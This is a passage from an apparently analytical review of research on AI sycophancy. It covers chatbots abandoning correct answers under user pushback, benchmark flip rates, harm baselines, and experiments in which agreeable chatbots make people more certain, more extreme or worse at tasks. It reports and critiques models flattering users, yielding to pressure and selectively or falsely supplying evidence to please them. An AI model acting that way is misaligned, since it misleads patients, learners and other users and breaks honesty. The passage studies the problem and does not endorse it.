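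If all 24 corrupting flips in the example happened to people who only asked whether the model was sure, and 60% of them followed the new answer, the flips made about 14 decisions worse. If all 24 instead happened to people who were pushing the wrong answer, and a firm reply would have persuaded a quarter of them, the flips made only 6 decisions worse. The flips could also do harm by making these people more certain, but that would have to be measured separately.

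The same reasoning applies to corrective flips, in which the model drops a wrong answer for the user's right one. The user already had the right answer, so the flip helps only if they would otherwise have accepted the wrong one.

Kim and colleagues argue that a model that yields to pressure gives up its most valuable medical answers, those that contradict what a patient hopes to hear. Their strongest evidence comes from 1,000 questions about biomedical research abstracts, answerable with yes, no or maybe. Over four rounds of objections, GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its right answers at least once, compared with 68.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers may still have been wrong, since there were three options. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. No patients took part, so the study doesn't show what either of the two imagined patients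 would have believed or done.

A model's response to one kind of challenge may also be a poor guide to its response to the other. Huang and Zhang gave models 240 short moral scenarios and compared a user who asserted the opposite verdict with one who questioned the verdict without offering another. They subtracted the changes that occurred without the user's message to isolate its effect. Asserting the opposite verdict moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, while questioning the verdict moved it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between the effects of the two kinds of challenge was −0.01.

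Huang and Zhang measured how often these verdicts changed, not whether they were right. The rankings were also more alike when the models had to answer yes or no. Still, the result suggests that a model can be among the worst for people who hold a mistaken opinion and among the safest for people who only ask it to check.

*Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of naming an alternative answer. For short factual answers, naming an alternative accounted for almost all of the flips. If users usually believe the answers they name, many of the flips in such tests would leave an existing error uncorrected rather than introduce a new one. But some users name an answer only to check it, and a flip could persuade them to believe it.

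### Compared with what?

Calling a missed correction "harm" assumes a comparison with a model that would have kept its answer. Without a chatbot, the second patient would have had the same mistaken belief.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define an action as harming someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under a chosen default action. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. Ordinarily she has only failed to benefit him. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him, because the default is now that he gets them. Similarly, whether a missed correction counts as harm depends on whether users are entitled to expect a correction.

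People can agree on the facts and still disagree about the default against which harm is measured. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies after an automated system overlooks an operable brain tumour. The family compares the outcome with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy because it is more accurate than people overall, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. The paper treats this as a disagreement about the right default, which its definition of harm leaves open.

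The 100 challenged questions in the left-hand column illustrate how the choice affects the numbers. Users would make 80 right decisions if they acted on all the first answers, and about 69 if they acted on the answers after the flips. Suppose they would have made 60 without any AI and 75 with advice from a human expert.

| Baseline | Right decisions | Result with the flipping model (69) |
|---|---|---|
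| No AI | 60 | 9 better |
| An AI that never flips | 80 | 11 worse |
| A human adviser | 75 | 6 worse |

A group of users can therefore benefit overall from using the chatbot and still be harmed by its flips. The comparison with a firmer AI isolates the effect of instability because it leaves the first answers unchanged. But a real model that yields less may differ in other ways. If its training also made it less responsive to evidence, as Ma and colleagues found can happen, it might do worse than the 80 in the table on questions where users have evidence to offer.

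A human adviser is a harder baseline to establish, because advisers can also give way when a client objects. A fair comparison would have to measure their accuracy after the same objections.

Guo, Wu and colleagues use another baseline to judge whether people and AI work well together, the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Even this baseline is ambiguous when the AI changes its answers, because "the AI alone" could mean its first answers or its final ones. The model's first answers are right 80 times out of 100 and its final answers 62 times. The users made 69 right decisions, which is below the first figure but above the second because they ignored some of the bad flips.

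Comparing totals can also hide harm to individuals. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but in their model 10% of all patients die from the second treatment when they would have recovered without it. They prove that an action's average effect equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so actions that do very different amounts of harm can have the same average effect. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that an action with the better average result can leave a large share of people worse off.

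The right-hand column of the example has the same feature. About 11 decisions get better and 7 get worse, which is a net gain but leaves some people worse off. Someone who thinks causing a loss is more than one and a half times as bad as producing an equal gain is good would still prefer a model that never flipped.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three of four base models ended more accurate than they started under every training method tested, but between 7% and 16% of their right answers turned wrong. A reader who looked only at accuracy would conclude that challenging these models was harmless.

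### Why one stability number is too little

The formula so far covers only right and wrong answers, but a model can also abstain, for example by saying that none of the diagnoses under discussion fits. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using 17 models and three sets of medical questions. They turned each multiple-choice question into a conversation and scored three behaviours separately.

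- Holding a right answer: the model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. The researchers then suggest the remaining wrong answers one at a time, and each time the model can stick or switch.
- Holding a safe abstention: the procedure is the same, but with the right answer removed, so the model should choose "None of the above" and keep it.
- Accepting a right correction: after the model has abstained against a wrong answer, the researchers suggest the right one. For comparison, they also record how often it adopts another wrong answer at this point.

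The table below shows results for five of the models on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The first two scores are shares of all questions, so a model loses points both for choosing badly at first and for switching later. The last two columns cover only cases in which the model first abstained.

| Model | Holds right answer | Holds abstention | Adopts right suggestion | Adopts wrong suggestion |
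|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 41.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8% | 33.8% | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 34.1% | 52.6% | 49.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% |

Qwen-2.5 72B kept its right answers about twice as often as Llama-3.1 8B, but Llama kept abstaining more often. Which one is safer depends on the user. Someone whose correct diagnosis is already under consideration would be better off with Qwen, while someone who keeps suggesting diseases that don't fit might be better off with Llama. Averaging the two scores would put Qwen ahead and hide Llama's advantage.

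The last two columns also have to be read together, because accepting right suggestions shows openness to correction only if the model accepts wrong ones less often. Qwen-3 32B accepted 47.7% of right suggestions and accepted wrong ones just as often. GPT-5.2 accepted nearly all the right ones and few of the wrong ones.

The paper also claims that abstention falls far more than accuracy when a question becomes a conversation, by 32.4 points against 16.4 on MedQA. That comparison is doubtful because the starting figures in its abstention table are identical to those in its accuracy table. The levels reported above don't depend on those starting figures. The suggestions were milder than most scripted objections, since the researchers invited the model to consider an alternative without telling it that it was wrong.

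An abstention is likely to do a different amount of harm from a wrong answer. A chatbot that withdraws a correct diagnosis and says it is unsure may lead the patient to see a doctor, whereas one that switches to the wrong disease may lead the patient to the wrong treatment. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when models abandoned a correct diagnosis, they gave a wrong one more often than they abstained, and many switched to the disease the user had suggested. Because an answer can be right, wrong or an abstention, there are six possible changes, and the formula needs a separate probability and amount of harm for each.

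Some researchers report more than one number for this reason. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses four flip rates and two stability rates, which take into account whether the model's answers and the user's opinion were right. These rates describe the model's behaviour more fully, but they don't measure what the user does afterwards.

### Which terms benchmarks measure

| Term | Do stability benchmarks measure it? |
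|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers (a) | Yes, on their own questions |
| Chance of a challenge (q) | No, because researchers decide which answers to challenge |
| Corrupting and corrective flips (c and k) | Yes, for scripted objections, though some tests pool them or report only one |
| Acceptance by the user (s) | No |
| Change of decision (d) | No |
| Cost or gain (L) | No, and most scores count every flip equally |

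Even the quantities that benchmarks measure may not apply to a particular user. An opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average in Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios, but by 91.7 points on the ten where its own answers had varied most. The risk of a flip could therefore be much higher than average for people who consult a chatbot about hard cases.

With some models, a user who objects only once may already face most of the risk of a changed answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), 70.5% of the changes that Claude Sonnet 5 made to its leading diagnosis over three rounds of objections had happened by the end of the first round. Further objections mattered more for Gemma-3-27B, whose share of changed diagnoses rose from 38.4% after one objection to 71.0% after three.

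A flip rate could still rank models correctly by harm if the missing terms were about the same for every model, but they may vary with how a model flips. Suppose one model gives up 10% of its right answers when challenged and explains each change so convincingly that 90% of users act on the new answer. Another gives up 30%, but backtracks so obviously that only 30% of users act on the new answer. Both models lead users to act on a wrong answer in 9% of the cases where users challenge a right one, even though the second model flips three times as often.

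## What happens to people's beliefs and decisions when a model sides with them?

No benchmark measures whether users accept a changed answer or act on it, because that takes experiments with people. Since 2025, several research teams have run related experiments on what happens when a chatbot agrees with its user. Most gave some participants a chatbot that sided with them and others one that didn't, then compared what the two groups believed, intended or did. Agreement affects people's judgments in most of these experiments, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison group, and stronger beliefs aren't always worse.

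### Personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of advice about quarrels, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

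The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, without knowing the forum's verdict. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or said, as the forum had, that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

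Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they believed they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how the ratings of people who received agreement differed from those of the other group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
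|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had views about their own conflicts. Willingness to make amends was about 10% lower after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, averaging roughly 4.5 instead of 5. The typical participant was still more willing than unwilling.

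None of the three experiments included a group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves. The comparison is useful to a developer deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be, but it doesn't show that agreeable replies make people more self-righteous than they would have been without advice.

It is also uncertain how many participants ended up with a worse judgment. The forum's verdict provides an outside standard for the imagined disputes, but nobody else judged the real ones, and some people who felt more in the right may have been right. The ratings also record only what people intended, and some who said they were unwilling to apologize may have done so later.

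Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source made a detectable difference. The reply's omissions may matter more. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared the two chatbots' replies and found that the sycophantic one was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

Each participant in these experiments had only one reading or conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships, so the effects may last longer than a few minutes after a chat.

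### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included the neutral comparison that the experiments on quarrels lacked. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people in all. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. The control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

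Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. According to the abstract, chatbots that disagreed made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain.

A more extreme attitude toward gun control isn't necessarily mistaken, because the issue has no agreed correct answer. The higher self-ratings of intelligence are easier to call a distortion, because a few minutes of agreement about politics is almost no evidence of how intelligent someone is.

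The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of a sycophantic reply changes people's views. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds for flips, a model that reverses its answer with a bare apology should mislead fewer people than one that also lists reasons for the new answer, but a flip rate counts both the same way.

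A model's agreement doesn't always strengthen people's initial leanings. In a 1,500-person experiment, advice from a measurably sycophantic model moved people away from those leanings on average, according to an abstract quoted by Human Progress.

### Why one-sided evidence can mislead a rational learner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that these effects could arise without vanity or careless thinking. In their model, a learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. She tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours and asks for more examples. An unbiased chatbot would draw them from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws them from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this and treats every example as independent evidence.

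Suppose hypothesis A is true, but someone thinks A and B are equally likely. If A is true, 80% of examples look like *a* and 20% like *b*. If B is true, the proportions are reversed. Seeing one *a* raises her probability for A to 80%, and seeing one *b* instead lowers it to 20%.

- With the unbiased chatbot, she has an 80% chance of seeing *a*. Her belief in A will on average be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, so she has moved towards the truth.
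- With the sycophantic chatbot, the example depends on which hypothesis she names. She is equally likely to name either, so *a* and *b* are equally likely to appear, and her average belief in A stays at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. If d₀ is the evidence she starts with and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then for any hypothesis h

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left-hand side is her belief after seeing the example, averaged over the hypotheses she might name and the examples she might see. It equals her belief before seeing it, so on average she learns nothing.

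But her own belief can move far from the average. If she names B and sees a *b*, her belief in B rises to 80%, and after three *b*s in a row it is above 98%. She is then more likely to name B again, which brings more examples of *b*. If many such learners carried on long enough, about half would become almost certain of the truth and half almost certain of the false hypothesis.

The proof assumes that the learner takes the examples to be unbiased and names each hypothesis with the probability she assigns it, for instance naming B 30% of the time when she gives it a 30% chance. If she always named her favourite instead, the examples would on average strengthen her belief in whichever hypothesis she favoured at the start. That would help her if her first impression was right and hurt her if it was wrong.

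### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a classic puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two." Participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and the cycle continued for three rounds.

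Every participant saw sequences that obeyed the true rule, but the chatbot chose them in different ways. For someone who guessed "goes up by two," a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
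| Chosen to fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw confirming sequences grew more confident and people who saw disconfirming ones grew less so, a difference of about one standard deviation. The confirming chatbot also made people surer of wrong answers. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 in the disconfirming group.

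The evidence that agreement prevented people from finding the rule is weaker. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be chance (p = 0.14). The fivefold difference between GPT-5.1's own choices and random sequences is statistically solid, but Batista and Griffiths didn't plan that comparison in advance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. These dropouts are too few to explain a gap of nearly 24 points in finding the rule, but they may have affected the confidence figures.

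In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which sequences to choose. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than when GPT-5.1 had no such instructions. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that selective facts influence beliefs more than praise does.

The chatbot in this experiment made people overconfident through its choice of examples, which an "Are you sure?" test wouldn't detect. It never abandoned an answer or said anything false about the numbers.

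### Spirals of belief

Three rounds are too few to show where such a process leads. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) followed it over 100 rounds by simulating both the user and the chatbot. The result comes from 10,000 simulated conversations for each setting, not from a mathematical proof.

The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, choosing in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot then looks up two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. In a share π of rounds, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. In the other rounds, it passes on one of the two pieces at random. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her beliefs by Bayes'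 rule.

Under these settings, each report multiplies her odds by 1.5, up or down. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has received 12 more reports for it than against it. The chance of this is below 1% with an impartial chatbot. It rises with π and reaches 50% when the chatbot flatters in every round, because the evidence then reflects only her own opinions. Even a chatbot that flatters in one round out of ten leads to significantly more cases of false certainty than an impartial one.

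Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that can choose which evidence to report but can't invent any. This lowered the risk but didn't remove it, because a selective chatbot can usually find true evidence for the false claim. In their settings, when the user voices that claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence favours it. An impartial chatbot would give the user evidence for the false claim only 40% of the time.

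The second remedy was to make the user suspicious, so that she knows the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how often it does so from its replies. She is much safer than the trusting user, and safest when the flattery is constant, because she notices the pattern and stops learning from the chatbot. But when it flatters her in 10–50% of rounds, she still becomes convinced of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the remedies doesn't solve the problem either. A suspicious user is at greater risk from a chatbot that selects true evidence than from one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder for her to detect.

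These results show that sycophancy can produce false convictions in someone who reasons perfectly from what she assumes. They don't show how often it does so in real life, since the simulation leaves out much of what protects or endangers real people:

- She has no other source of information. A friend, a doctor or a newspaper would interrupt the loop.
- She knows exactly how strongly each piece of evidence should count and never tires of new evidence.
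- She begins at 50%. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the risk in every condition.
- The trusting user is ideal only in her arithmetic, because she is wrong about where the evidence comes from.

The value of π for real chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rough estimate of 50–70%, based on the SycEval benchmark. But SycEval measures how often a model switches to the user's side after a challenge, which isn't the same as how often it picks evidence to please the user. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

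A low flip rate wouldn't rule out a spiral. The simulated chatbot supports whichever claim the user voiced last, so it switches sides only when she does. Once she has settled on the false claim, it supports that claim in every round and looks stable.

### Decisions with right and wrong answers

To test whether agreement makes decisions worse, researchers need a task they can score. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted income and the other predicted wine quality. Each student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a more corrective one, in varying order, with 10–15 minutes for each.

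Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model first compared the student's message with the solutions and listed any misconceptions in it. Both chatbots received this list, but only the sycophantic one had instructions to go along with the student's beliefs.

The researchers then tested the repaired programs on new data, on a scale where 0% means no better than the faulty program and 100% means as good as the fully corrected one. Students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot they averaged 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), though results varied widely among students.

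The students' working records show how this happened. Students relied on both chatbots about equally often and expressed misconceptions about equally often with each. But they spent 47.4% of their time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. Over-relying meant bringing the chatbot a mistaken idea, receiving confirmation and acting on it. One student asked a misguided question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several turns trying to make it run. Correction didn't always help. Another student believed that the program wasn't overfitting (matching its training data too closely to work on new data) and dismissed the corrective chatbot's accurate explanation that it was.

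The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from certainly false to certainly true. Their confidence moved towards the right answers only with the corrective chatbot, but the number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly. The main effect was again on confidence, and the students mostly kept their mistaken beliefs because the sycophantic chatbot didn't challenge them.

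This is stronger evidence of harm than a rating of attitudes, because the students' work was measurably worse by an independent standard. Still, two features of the design probably made the difference larger than it would be in ordinary use. The corrective chatbot had help from a model that had seen the solutions, which an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have. The researchers also encouraged students to write down their own theories and ask about them. In pilot sessions, students who just asked what was wrong with the code revealed few beliefs for a chatbot to agree with, and the two versions behaved alike. Users who ask open questions may therefore be largely protected.

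The comparison is also with a better chatbot rather than no chatbot. On average, the sycophantic chatbot left the programs about as good as before, so most of the harm is missed improvement.

### When the user's errors reappear in the advice

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items in four imaginary survival scenarios. For each scenario, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The model was ordinary GPT-4o, with no instructions to agree or disagree. The researchers scored all rankings against those of experts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top places.

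Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 errors, meaning items that weren't among the experts' choices. For every four additional errors in a participant's first ranking, GPT-4o's advice contained about one more error. Final rankings tended to be worse when GPT-4o repeated a larger share of the participant's errors. The predicted difference in the final score between repeating none of them and repeating all of them was 0.092.

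Koyuturk and colleagues describe this as user errors spreading into the advice and then into the decision. The data fit that account but show only a correlation, because the study did not randomize which errors GPT-4o repeated. At least three other explanations fit the same pattern.

- Some wrong items look useful to almost everyone. If a compass seems essential but experts rank it low, a participant and GPT-4o could both choose it independently, and the participant would keep it in the final ranking with or without the advice.
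- Some participants may argue harder for their errors. Their insistence could lead GPT-4o to repeat an item, while their conviction would have kept it in the final ranking anyway.
- The researchers took GPT-4o's recommendation from the whole conversation, using a second model to extract it where necessary. If a participant had already settled on a ranking and GPT-4o then endorsed it, the decision would have shaped the advice.

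An experiment could separate these by randomly assigning GPT-4o to repeat or drop a participant's errors. Asking GPT-4o to rank the items without seeing anyone's list would also help by showing which errors it makes unprompted.

Koyuturk and colleagues randomised only the training that participants received halfway through. 32 participants learned how to avoid sycophantic answers, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of their messages and asking for criticism. The other 28 received general tips on writing clear requests. After the training on sycophancy, GPT-4o was much less likely to put a participant's wrong item in exactly the same position (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it repeated wrong items about as often as before, and final rankings didn't detectably improve.

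The training changed one measure of the model's deference, but people's decisions did not visibly change. With only 60 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in their decisions. The result still illustrates the risk of relying on a surrogate measure, because the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the copied positions.

### A chatbot that gives way during the conversation

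In the experiments so far, the chatbot either agreed from the beginning or had no fixed position to give up. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had it disagree from the start. They asked 266 Americans for their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service, and instructed GPT-4o to argue the opposite. One group debated this chatbot for at least ten minutes. A second group did the same with a version given their background and views. The control group read a single opposing statement, could search the web, and wrote down their thoughts.

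The researchers measured everyone's opinion before and after on a five-point scale. They also asked GPT-4o for its own rating at the end of each conversation.

| Group | Average change in people's opinions | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement only | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbot had moved most of the way from opposition to neutrality by the end, despite its instructions. People's opinions changed hardly more than in the control group. The estimated effect of the standard chatbot was 0.12 points, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly half a point. The figures come from about 250 people. (The paper gives the total as 259, but its group sizes add up to 249.)

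The design doesn't show that a chatbot can give way without affecting its user, because the averages count the size of each change and ignore its direction. Someone who moved a point towards the chatbot counts the same as someone who became a point more entrenched, so a group in which half the people softened and half hardened would look the same as one in which everyone softened.

The comparison also lacks a chatbot that held firm. Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme and less certain. If GPT-4o had kept to its position, it might have changed participants' opinions more, so its yielding could explain why they changed so little. In that case, the harm would be a failure to correct users who were mistaken. Jiang and colleagues can't tell whether yielding had this effect or none, because they didn't control when or whether the chatbot gave way. That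 depended on what participants wrote, and people who argue well may also rarely change their minds.

Besides objecting, their participants made emotional appeals and told personal stories, and these messages were the most likely to precede a shift in GPT-4o's stance. A personal story can contain new information, so some of these shifts may have been reasonable responses to evidence rather than to pressure.

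A flip after repeated challenges differs from the agreement in all of these experiments because the user has already seen the other answer. The students with the sycophantic chatbot often got no correction to weigh against their own idea, while the hiker's chatbot gave her the right answer three times before reversing itself. She might trust the reversal less for that reason and look the answer up, or she might trust it more because a chatbot that drops an answer it had defended seems to have reconsidered. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to give everyone the same right answer and the same script of objections, and randomize whether the chatbot gives in. None of the experiments above did that, so their effect sizes can't be used directly in the harm formula as the chance that a user accepts a flipped answer.

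## Does a wavering model lose trust, and is that trust better placed?

If the hiker grows suspicious when her chatbot reverses its answer, the visible wavering acts as a warning, and the model loses trust it hadn't earned. If she takes the reversal as a sign of careful thought, she trusts the model more just as its answer becomes wrong. But suspicion could also lead a user to reject the right answer when the model has corrected a mistake.

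### Contradictions that people notice

The best evidence that wavering works as a warning comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen people first used ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. They then repeated the tasks with a list of suggested follow-up messages, including "I think you are wrong. Try again."

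ChatGPT sometimes contradicted itself within a single reply and sometimes between replies, including when it changed its answer after a challenge. Participants who noticed the contradictions often asked more questions. One participant had to work out whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and then reached the right answer. Another participant said that inconsistent answers to simple questions made them trust ChatGPT less, and submitted a different answer from the one it gave.

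In the first round of tasks, participants often over-relied on ChatGPT and rarely under-relied on it. They ended up agreeing with 9 of its 13 wrong first answers and rejected only 1 of its 34 right ones. When they repeated the tasks with follow-up messages, they submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Participants said they became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer and more confident when it repeated one. Repetition is a good reason for confidence only if the model repeats right answers more reliably than wrong ones, and not every model does. In the test on biomedical abstracts by Kim, Luo and colleagues, GPT-5 changed a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones, so an answer that survived every challenge was less likely to be right than its answers were on average.

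Kim and colleagues followed the think-aloud study with a controlled experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared reply from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the reply included an explanation and links to sources.

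Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

| Theta's wrong answer came with | Participants who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% |
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% |
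| A self-contradictory explanation | 69.7% |

A contradiction therefore seems to cancel the extra persuasiveness of an explanation. But about seven in ten people still gave the wrong answer, even though the reply contained evidence against it. The difference between the two kinds of explanation is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but its cause is less certain because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. People may have found the wrong answers to those three questions less plausible anyway. The contradictory replies also included facts that pointed to the right answer, which a model may not provide when it changes its answer after an objection that gives no reasons.

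The experiment can't show whether contradictions also cause under-reliance, because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. Under-reliance was common even without contradictions. Participants rejected 33% of right answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, and 20% of those that came with both.

Suppose a contradiction makes people 14 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. With two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the doubt would improve decisions overall only if more than half of the contradicted answers were wrong.

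### Agreement that seems sincere

A flip can raise trust if the user reads it as honest reconsideration. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) studied how tone affects whether users read it that way. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Every version was designed to open with a balanced overview. Some versions then switched to arguing for the participant's side, while others kept presenting both sides. Some praised the participant ("That's an excellent point!"), while others kept a neutral, professional tone.

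Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, based on whether its replies seemed artificial, insincere or designed to please.

| | Praises the user | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts to the user's side | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Stays balanced | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Shifting made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised the user and more authentic when its tone was neutral. This interaction was small but statistically significant (p = 0.033). The written comments fit this pattern. Among participants whose chatbot both shifted and praised them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man." A participant whose chatbot shifted in a neutral tone noticed the agreement but attributed it to "making good points," although the chatbot had instructions to agree.

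Sun and Wang conclude that neutral agreement raises trust and flattering agreement lowers it. However, they report the interaction between agreement and flattery for authenticity, and link it to trust through a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect on trust passes through authenticity. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so general liking for the chatbot could have raised both.

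The same study offers some support for the idea that people see a chatbot as more competent when it agrees with them. People whose chatbot took their side said they felt less irritated and looked for flaws less than people whose chatbot stayed balanced. This lower resistance was associated with higher ratings of the chatbot's reliability, knowledge and expertise. Yet the chatbot that took their side gave a more one-sided account of the subject.

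Many participants may not have noticed the shift, and users who don't notice wavering can't take it as a warning. On a seven-point scale of how far the chatbot adjusted to their views, participants rated the shifting version 4.58 and the balanced one 4.01. Most of the novices in the debugging study by Bo and colleagues also did not detect the sycophancy.

These results suggest that if a developer trains a model to stop flattering users but leaves its flip rate unchanged, the remaining flips may look more sincere and mislead more people. This is still a conjecture, because Sun and Wang chose a topic without a right answer and did not measure whether the trust was deserved. Their chatbot also moved from a balanced view to one side, which is a milder change than reversing an answer.

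### A model that holds firm when it is wrong

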